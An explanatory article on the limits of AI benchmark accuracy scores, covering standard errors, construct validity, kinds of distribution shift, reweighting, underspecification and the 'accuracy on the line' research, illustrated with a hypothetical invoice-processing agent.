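# Why standard AI benchmarks fail to measure distribution shift, confidence calibration and cascading failures

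## What a benchmark score measures

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks report a single number, accuracy, which is the share of tasks a system gets right. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and customers look at them when they choose one. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk (Reuel, 2025, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*).

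Anyone who puts a system to work also needs to know how well it handles inputs unlike those on the test (distribution shift), whether its confidence matches how often it is right (calibration), and whether one wrong output in a long job makes later ones wrong too (cascading failure). Accuracy measures none of these because of how a benchmark score is produced.

A benchmark has a set of tasks, or items, an answer key that gives the correct result for each, and a scoring rule that marks the system's outputs, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average mark goes on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems from best to worst. The definition in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers typically adopt all of this as "a shared framework for comparing AI models".

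Invoices are a good example because most of them have a clear right answer. In *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave eight models from OpenAI and Google pictures of business documents and asked them to extract named fields, such as the seller, the date and the total. After standardizing date formats and spacing, they counted a field as correct only if it exactly matched the answer key. On 500 clean, synthetic invoices, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 96.5% of the fields right.

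### The score as an estimate

The 500 test invoices are made up, so the model's score on them matters only because it suggests how well the model would read other invoices. Generalizing from the test invoices to others requires statistical inference.

A distribution is the range of possible inputs and correct answers, together with how often each occurs. In an accounts department, a one-page invoice from a regular supplier might turn up every day and a handwritten credit note once a year. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items on a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of this kind. If *s*ᵢ is the mark on item *i* and there are *n* items, the score is

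accuracy = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

and it estimates the average success rate over the whole distribution. Another draw of items would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from draw to draw, and for right-or-wrong marks it is

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / *n*).

A score of 95% on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 93.6% to 96.4%. If another system scores 96% on a separate test of the same size, the difference is too small to show that it is better. If both systems take the same test, Miller recommends comparing them item by item, which usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference.

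The formula assumes that the items are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from the same distribution and that drawing one has no bearing on the next. Benchmarks often violate independence. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping in the results of Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled from 0.44 points to 1.34. Invoices are also grouped by supplier. Suppose the 1,000 test invoices come from 40 suppliers, 25 from each, and the system reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always incorrectly. The test then has only 40 independent observations, and the standard error rises from 0.7 points to about 3.4.

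In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which separates two quantities that evaluators often conflate. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the specific questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they must account for chance in which questions were included in the test. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

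Even when generalized beyond the test set, the accuracy estimate applies only to similar invoices. If the company starts buying from abroad, the standard error of 0.7 points doesn't apply to the foreign invoices. Testing on 100,000 invoices from the same pile would reduce the standard error to 0.07 points but provide no more information about accuracy on foreign ones.

### Construct validity

Construct validity, a concept AI researchers borrowed from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Reuel's example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Developers present a GPQA score, 87% in one case, as a score for "graduate-level reasoning". Reuel doubts that multiple-choice questions in three subjects can support such a broad claim.

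*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how benchmark makers deal with the problem. The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored them and what the paper concluded.

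Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most papers left out even the simple margin of error worked out above. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure. Most papers defined their subject, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". The choice of tasks affects the statistics most directly. Just 7.0% of the benchmarks relied on random sampling alone, while 12.3% simply used data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles large numbers.

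The 16% figure describes the papers that introduced benchmarks, and a gap of 30 points on thousands of items hardly needs a significance test. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, and it stops in 2024. Most papers had one main reviewer, and where two people read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The team judged GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, to be generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but had reservations about readers who treat the result as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

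The review looked at papers, so it couldn't show what happens when models take the tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct and the tests distinguished them, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. BBQ, a social bias benchmark, is often the only bias test in reports on new commercial models, yet its accuracy rankings were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. These results make it risky to infer what a score measures from the test's label, though similar rankings don't prove that two tests measure the same thing, since a better-trained model may improve at everything.

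### What a single score is good for

Benchmarks have still served the field well, mostly as a way to rank systems. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the best evidence for this. Researchers retrained the main image-recognition designs of the 2010s on ImageNot, a dataset that resembles ImageNet in size and little else, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures don't carry over, even between similar datasets. The essay makes more cautious claims about language models, which train on much of the web. Nobody can be sure which of them have already trained on material like the test, and a weaker model may score higher because it trained on more of that material.

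A single score is still useful in some ways. A low one is informative almost regardless of the objections above, since a system that gets 60% of clean invoices wrong isn't ready for messy ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also advises developers to keep a fixed set of tasks that their system already handles and rerun it continuously, because a falling score means that something has broken. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, publishes guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that summary figures such as mean accuracy are "useful for headline comparisons but are insufficient on their own".

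### Two invoice agents, both at 95%

Reading an invoice is one step, but companies increasingly want the whole job done. That calls for an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading their results. The harness is the software around the model that gives it context and tools and runs its steps. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's steps and observations in one run. Anthropic stresses that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together, so the score applies to that combination and its settings. Published results seldom include enough of those settings for others to repeat the test. Of the 50,461 reported results that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers, 96.5% lack at least one necessary detail.

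Evaluators often grade an agent by the final state of its environment. In Anthropic's example, the outcome of a flight-booking task is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent claims in its closing message. This rule is sensible, but used alone it ignores the steps the agent took to get there. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 kinds of task, including office work such as invoice matching. It reports the final state, whether the agent broke a rule along the way, and whether the evidence supports the agent's account.

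They also ran each task a second time, starting with one piece of information out of date and correcting it when the agent came to use it. The correct end result was the same in both runs. Across 360 model-task pairs, 52 successes became failures and 20 failures became successes. Each version ran only once, so some of these changes are due to chance, but chance alone would produce about equal numbers in each direction.

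Suppose a company tests an agent for its accounts department. The agent reads an invoice, matches it to a purchase order, enters it in the ledger and schedules the payment, and it can pass doubtful cases to a clerk. The test consists of 1,000 past invoices from regular suppliers, with the correct entry for each. The test harness restores the company's records to a clean state before each invoice. Two versions of the agent, A and B, each get 950 invoices right.

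Version A finds the total by reading the invoice, so an unfamiliar layout rarely causes errors. Version B relies on where each regular supplier prints the total, so it makes mistakes when a new supplier prints it elsewhere. The test includes no new suppliers, so it doesn't distinguish the two versions. Berghaus and colleagues found a similar problem with real models. On clean invoices, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 96.3%, within 0.2 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On scanned receipts, it got 53.9% of the fields right, while Gemini got 87.5%. The receipts called for a different set of fields, so poor scans may not explain the whole drop, but the scores on clean invoices did not show the gap.

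The two versions also differ in the probability they attach to each entry. Version A gives lower probabilities to most of the entries that turn out wrong, so a clerk who checks the low-probability entries will catch most of the mistakes. Version B gives every entry 99%. The answer key contains only ledger entries, and the scoring rule ignores the probabilities. Such rules are the norm. In the Oxford review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring.

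The score also doesn't show whether one mistake leads to others. Version A looks up the supplier's bank details in a verified register for each payment. Version B saves the account number it has read to the supplier's record and uses it again the following month. Models read account numbers less accurately than any other field on the clean invoices of Berghaus and colleagues, confusing the digit zero with the letter O. In the company's daily work, one such error by version B would misdirect every later payment to that supplier. On the test, the harness wipes the record before the next invoice, so the error counts as one wrong item in 1,000, the same as a wrong date from version A.

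## Distribution shift and what a fixed test set cannot show

Version B of the invoice agent gets the total wrong when a new supplier prints it in an unfamiliar place. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of inputs a system was trained or tested on and the distribution of inputs it receives in use. Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as a reference set, here the test invoices, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

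### Kinds of shift

Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. Let *x* be an input, such as the image of an invoice, and *y* the correct answer. The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each pairing of the two. There are two equivalent ways of splitting it, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*)

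Here *p*(*x*) is how often each input occurs, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of each answer given the input. In the second version, *p*(*y*) is how often each answer occurs, and *p*(*x* | *y*) is the probability of each input given the answer.

In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes and *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. If suppliers start sending scans instead of typed invoices, the agent's inputs change, but the correct total is still the one printed on the page.

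In label shift, *p*(*y*) changes and *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) is motivated by medical diagnosis, where a disease can become more common and still cause the same symptoms. Suppose the invoice agent must also flag duplicates, and faulty billing software raises their share from 1% to 5%. If 80% of duplicates and 2% of genuine invoices repeat a recent amount from the same supplier, the chance that an invoice with a repeated amount is a duplicate rises from 29% to 68%. An agent that learned to let such invoices through is now usually wrong about them, even though duplicates look the same as before.

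In concept shift, the rule that links inputs to answers, *p*(*y* | *x*), changes. Say the company decides in January to book software subscriptions as operating costs instead of equipment. The invoices look the same as in December, but the old entries are now wrong. Nobody could detect this change from the new invoices alone. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are suddenly swapped while the photographs stay the same.

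Real shifts often combine these types. A company that starts buying from abroad gets new layouts, more invoices in foreign currency, and different tax codes for the same goods. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics find pure covariate shift and pure label shift too narrow for many common tasks. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still applies all three categories, though, to the large general-purpose models behind today's agents.

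### Other reasons for a lower score

A system can score lower on new data for reasons other than shift. For example, chance alone could easily explain a drop of one point on 1,000 invoices.

Another is that the new items may be harder for any system. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with software that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to pick out. A model trained in one region would do worse on images from a denser one, but a model trained in the denser region might also do worse on them. To isolate the effect of the shift, Koh and colleagues keep the test images fixed and change the training data. If a model trained on similar images does much better on the same test, the difficulty of the images can't explain the gap.

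This check sometimes rules out distribution shift. Koh and colleagues studied records of pedestrian stops by New York police, using models to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations. Training models on the groups with the worst results didn't reduce the differences, so the team attributed them to noisier data for those groups.

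Researchers also test models by adding random noise or artificial snow to images. These changes alter the distribution in a way that the tester has chosen and can describe, and a model that handles them may still fail in a new hospital or country. An attacker instead searches for an input that a particular model gets wrong, for instance by altering a few pixels of an invoice until the model misreads the total. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, point out that such changes have to be finely tuned, because models handle random ones much better. A model's performance under attack is therefore weak evidence of how often it fails on ordinary new inputs.

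### Reweighting the score

Some shifts only change the mix of familiar inputs, and then simple arithmetic can correct the score. Suppose 90% of the 1,000 test invoices are typed and 10% are scanned, and the agent gets 98% of the typed ones and 68% of the scanned ones right. Its score is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%.

If half the invoices in daily use are scanned, expected accuracy is

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 68% = 83%.

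The agent and its accuracy on each type are unchanged. The same calculation works item by item if each test invoice gets a weight equal to its type's share in use divided by that type's share in the test. The weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a typed invoice and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a scanned one.

The corrected figure is less certain than the original because it depends heavily on only 100 scanned invoices. Its standard error is about 2.3 points, compared with 0.7 for the original score. It is also reliable only if the scans in daily use resemble those in the test.

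Reweighting needs the accuracy for each type, which a single score doesn't provide. An overall 95% is compatible with any accuracy from 50% to 100% on the scanned invoices. Someone who knew just the score and the two mixes could conclude only that accuracy in use would be between 75% and 97%.

### Inputs the test never samples

The worse case is a type of invoice that the test leaves out. If the test has no foreign invoices and a fifth of the invoices in use are foreign, the weight for a foreign invoice is 0.2 divided by zero. The textbook chapter gives the weight in this situation as infinity, which is a way of saying that the method has broken down, since there is no foreign invoice in the test to carry the weight. If the agent still gets 95% of the other invoices right, its overall accuracy is

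0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × *b* = 76% + 0.2*b*,

where *b* is its accuracy on foreign invoices. Since *b* could be anything from 0% to 100%, overall accuracy could be anything from 76% to 96%.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method based on the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one example, a model trained on census data to predict whether people in West Virginia have jobs is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method trains a second model to tell the two states' records apart. Records that this model can't place with confidence represent the kinds of people found in both states, and the method can compare the states directly only for these people.

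It then splits the loss of accuracy into three parts, each with a different cause. First, Maryland may have more of the kinds of people for whom the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia. Second, people with the same characteristics may have a different chance of having a job in Maryland. Third, Maryland may have groups of people who were rare or absent in the training data. Reweighting the old records may help with the first problem, but the second calls for new labels or new variables, and the third calls for data on those groups.

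A test score estimates a system's success on the distribution that supplied the test items. The general argument against relying on this score assumes that the system will meet a different distribution in use, including inputs that the test could not have sampled. Two systems can agree on every input the test could sample and disagree on the rest, as versions A and B do. The score alone therefore sets no upper or lower limit on success with the inputs the test could not sample.

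Every prediction from past cases to new ones has this gap, and people bridge it with an extra assumption. For the foreign invoices, it might be that the agent reads any clearly printed invoice equally well, whatever the country. That assumption is plausible for version A and false for version B, and one can't tell from the 95% score which version one has.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) includes a proof about estimating a classifier's accuracy on new inputs without their correct labels. Even if we know the old distribution completely and can see every new input, we can determine the accuracy of a classifier about which we know nothing else only if our assumptions about the shift settle what *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given an input, is for the new data. Every method of estimating accuracy without new labels therefore depends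 on some assumption about the shift, and can fail when a different one holds.

Smoothness is one candidate. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that a standard formula for limiting the error on new data breaks down when some new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, because one of its terms could then take any value. They repair it by pairing new inputs with old ones, mostly close neighbors, and assuming that the model's output can't change too fast as the input changes. In outline, their limit is

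new error ≤ old error + *a* × (distance between old and new inputs) + *b* × (difference between their correct answers).

The number *a* is larger when the model's output can change more sharply, and *b* (unrelated to the *b* above) is larger when the error depends more on the correct answer. For version B, moving the total by a few centimeters can change the answer completely, so *a* is enormous and the limit is useless. Estimating the last term also takes labeled examples of the new inputs, and a company that has those can test the agent on them directly.

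Another possible assumption is that accuracy on new data follows accuracy on old data in some regular way, which is a matter for experiment.

### The ImageNet re-collection

How far accuracy falls under distribution shift has to be measured. The best-known experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and most of them used image classifiers far smaller than today's models.

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labeled by what they show, and in the 2010s it was the main benchmark for image recognition. Recht and colleagues tried to make a second test set just like the original. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid annotators nearly the same instructions. Each annotator saw a grid of 48 pictures and picked those that showed, say, a goldfish. The team recorded the share of annotators who picked each picture, which they called its "selection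 frequency", and chose 10,000 new pictures to match the original images on this measure.

Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 83% to 72%. The team considered three explanations for the drop. With 10,000 images, chance could account for only about one point. The newest models had gained slightly more on the new images than on the old ones, the opposite of what would be expected if years of tuning models to the old test had inflated its scores. The remaining explanation was some difference between the two distributions, despite the effort to match them.

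"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also compared three ways of choosing pictures from the same pool. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original test set when the new pictures were matched to it by how often annotators picked them. It was 3.2 points below with only pictures that at least 70% of annotators had picked, and 2.1 points above with the most frequently picked pictures. All three sets had correct labels, so the selection rule, a detail few leaderboard readers would ask about, changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

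A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Recht and colleagues had typically shown each picture to about ten annotators, so the selection frequencies were noisy. If seven out of ten people pick a photograph, the share of all annotators who would pick it might be 60% or 80%. ImageNet's photographs had already been selected for quality, but the new pool contained many poor ones. A new photograph with a score of seven was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same score to be a poor one that had scored well by chance.

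Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 annotators per picture. The originals averaged 85.2% and the supposedly matched ones 80.7%. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, plus or minus 1.5. Most of the drop came from pictures that people also found less clear. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that models do worse on equivalent photographs, but it's still good evidence that a careful team can change the distribution without noticing, and that accuracy can move by about eight points as a result.

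### Shifts between hospitals, countries and users

Koh and colleagues studied shifts that were already known. Their WILDS benchmark combines ten datasets in which the new data come from a different hospital, country, camera or group of people. The table gives results for five of them, as percentages. For the satellite images, both figures are for the region with the lowest accuracy.

| Task | What differs in the new data | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
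|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumors in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Year | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing method and class names in code | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst-served demographic group, against the average | 92.2 | 56.0 |

The wheat and satellite rows are the strongest evidence, because the two figures in each row come from the same kind of test data and only the training data differ. The tumor figures compare images from different hospitals, so some of that 23-point gap could reflect harder images. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make models robust to shift, but these helped little except on the toxic comments, where a method that focuses on the group the model does worst on raised accuracy for that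 group from 56% to 70%.

WILDS can't show how common such drops are, because the team included only datasets where accuracy fell substantially. They left out others, including several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews where accuracy fell only modestly. A company that starts buying from abroad might see a large drop or a modest one.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with equal test scores may not degrade equally under distribution shift. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Held-out data is data from the training distribution that the developers set aside for testing.

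The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.3 a day when β = 0.5 and *D* = 5, and also when β = 0.4 and *D* = 10. Early case counts can't be used to tell such pairs apart, but the epidemics they imply differ later on, and the paper shows two pairs that fit the same early data and predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

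They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. All scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The team then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's ordinary score did little to predict its stress-test score. Copies of a larger, more accurate model showed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images and 0.1 on ordinary ones.

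Average accuracy on the pixelated photographs was 19.7%, so most of the loss of accuracy was common to all 50 copies and the seed explained little of it. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the spread in accuracy among the copies was only about twice the ordinary spread.

Other cases were closer to practical use. Ten versions of a model that detects eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. When language models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but they differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

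Versions A and B of the invoice agent are a case of underspecification, and *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) helps explain how a version like B arises. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, a classifier may learn to use the background even when the animal's shape is enough to tell them apart. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues used handwritten digits that the classifier could sort perfectly by shape, and added a color that usually matched the right answer. The classifier still used the color, and the more reliable the color was in training, the worse the classifier did when the team reversed it in the test. In the same way, an agent may learn where regular suppliers print the total even though the word "Total" beside the number would be enough.

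Koh and colleagues found less of a problem in WILDS. Excluding two datasets that measure small groups, the average standard deviation across repeated training runs was 2.6 points on out-of-distribution data and 2.0 on in-distribution data. They suggest this may be because WILDS provides training data from many sources and a separate set of shifted data for choosing between models. Choosing on shifted data worked at least as well for them as choosing on in-distribution data, although an earlier study of a different collection, DomainBed, found the opposite. The invoice company could keep every invoice from a few suppliers out of development and use them to compare versions A and B. That would probably expose version B's trouble with new layouts, but it wouldn't show how either version handles a change in the tax rules.

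## Whether accuracy on a test predicts accuracy on other data

A model that scores 95% on familiar invoices could logically have any accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In practice, the two accuracies may still move together closely enough for the score to be a good guide. *Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found this for a wide range of image models. If the result held everywhere, two models with the same test score would also do about equally well on a new supplier's invoices, so versions A and B of the invoice agent could hardly exist.

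### The straight line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from older statistical methods such as logistic regression to the best neural networks of the time. They used pairs of datasets, training each model on the first dataset of a pair and testing it on held-out images from the first and on images from the second. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on the first dataset on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the second on the vertical axis.

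For many pairs, the points fell close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for, so a perfect fit is 1. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The pretrained models in the table had been trained on ImageNet before any wildlife photographs.

| Old data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
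| CIFAR-10 | A re-collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The re-collection by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (pretrained models) | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs (models trained from scratch) | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

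The fits are this good only after a change of scale. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a straight line on ordinary percentages would eventually run into the ceiling. Miller and colleagues therefore used the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which replaces a percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The line is then

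Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + offset.

Suppose the slope is 1 and the offset is −0.6. A model that scores 90% on the old test gets 75% on the new data, one that scores 95% gets 85%, and one that scores 99% gets 96%. Models that score higher on the old test also score higher on the new data, and their scores drop by fewer percentage points.

Training a model for longer, changing its settings or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why. Picture two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with *d* dimensions, and a classifier as a flat boundary between them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them apart in some random direction. Miller and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

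Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. The random movement hardly matters because, in a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one a given classifier relies on. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the models have learned, so it doesn't cover a shift that hits the very feature they depend on.

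### Ranking and level

A rising line between old and new accuracy preserves the ranking of models, and this half of the objection has better support. For shifts like the ImageNet re-collection, Miller and colleagues conjecture that a line predicts new accuracy to within one percentage point for models trained only on the old data in the ordinary way. Two models with predicted scores less than two points apart could still swap places. The ImageNot experiment also supports the claim about rankings, because image-recognition designs kept their order on a very different dataset.

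Test accuracy alone does not predict the level of accuracy on new data, because the slope and offset are specific to each shift. Finding them requires testing several models on labeled examples of the new data. With a different offset, the agent that scores 95% on domestic invoices could get 60% of foreign invoices right instead of 85%. The company needs to know the agent's accuracy on foreign invoices before letting it make payments abroad.

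Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels for that data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten of them on 29 datasets, with 1,444 models. The methods worked on images with artificial corruptions, which earlier research on them had mostly used, but did poorly on the more varied shifts that occur naturally.

### Where the line breaks

The starkest exception Miller and colleagues report involves tumor images from different hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the original hospitals ranged in accuracy from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random variation in training can't fully explain it. Artificially varying the training images reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

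Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures produced another exception, with an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93. This fits their theory, which allows the clouds to change size but not shape.

Pretraining sometimes changed the linear relationship between accuracy on the test and accuracy on other data. ImageNet pretraining did so for the wildlife photographs but not for the satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with wildlife cameras in new positions but help less with pictures taken from directly overhead.

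In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) reversed the correlation, so that models with higher accuracy on the old data had lower accuracy on the new data. They did this by combining wrong labels in the training data with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. In one experiment, a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. The digit's color was a hint, but a weaker one in the new data. Accuracy on the old and new data rose together when few training labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were wrong.

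They repeated this on satellite images with more than 400 models, adding label noise with a probability of 0.5 and linking what an image showed to its region. The correlation was negative among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. It was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the models did not fit every wrong label.

An invoice agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a clerk mistyped some of the past ledger entries, and the company trains an agent until it reproduces all of them. The agent can't predict a mistyped entry from the printed total, so it has to use something else, perhaps a logo or the last digits of the invoice number. Relying on any one of these irrelevant details does little harm on familiar invoices, but on new ones many of them change together and the small errors add up.

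Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. They assume that the shift leaves the relevant features unchanged and, on average, moves the irrelevant ones against the model's weights on them. If the model also classifies its correct cases by a small enough margin, the chance that the shift turns a correct answer into a wrong one is at least 1 − *e*^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the model uses. More training data doesn't solve the problem, because at a fixed rate of labeling errors, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels for the model to memorize. In their simulations, larger noisy datasets raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the shifted one.

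A label noise rate of one half is extreme, and the reversal depended on models memorizing the errors. The result proves that the line can reverse under conditions that can occur in practice, but it is weaker evidence that this happens often.

### Spurious correlations and misspecified benchmarks

The classifier that recognizes cows by the grass under them has learned a spurious correlation, a relationship that helps in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes the answer right. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to spot collapsed lungs in chest images. Many of the images with collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. Such a model could miss collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been treated yet.

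If shortcuts like this were common and harmful, training methods that discourage them should beat ordinary training on new data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods on seven image datasets and found that careful ordinary training did as well as any of them. This result and the straight line led many researchers to think that harmful spurious correlations were rare in practice.

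Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that accuracy on the original data predicts accuracy on shifted data because the benchmarks don't include the shifts that would make shortcuts fail.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. In the training photographs, 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground, which is grass for cows and sand for camels. One model classifies them by the ground alone and gets 95% right. Another uses only the animal's shape and gets 90% right anywhere. In a new country where 92% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the first model still scores higher, at 92% to 90%. On a benchmark made from that country's photographs, accuracy would follow the line, and the model using the shortcut would rank first. In a country where half the cows stand on sand and half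 the camels on grass, the first model's accuracy drops to 50%, while the second's stays at 90%.

Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark well-specified if its shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for this. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition in words: the misleading correlation must reverse in the new data, or become weak enough relative to the noise. In the example, the shape model is more accurate only when fewer than 90% of the animals are on their usual ground. When the conditions hold, the linear relationship between accuracy on the test and accuracy on the new data disappears.

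Salaudeen and colleagues then audited leading datasets, including ones from the WILDS and DomainBed collections. Most still showed the line, and only a "few" were well specified. They suggest building better datasets by looking for events that disrupt old patterns, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI also reports their advice not to average results across datasets, because an average can hide the result on the dataset that matters.

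A missing line doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, though. Miller and colleagues found that many near-copies of the same few images in a test set can also scatter the results, and near-copies may be part of the problem with the tumor data. The audit also doesn't rule out using the line as a forecast, because a dataset that is useless for exposing shortcuts can still resemble the shifts that most systems meet. If suppliers abroad print their totals in the usual place, version B will do fine there. The disagreement is therefore about how often real shifts break the shortcuts that models have learned, and a researcher can't find that out by picking only datasets where they break.

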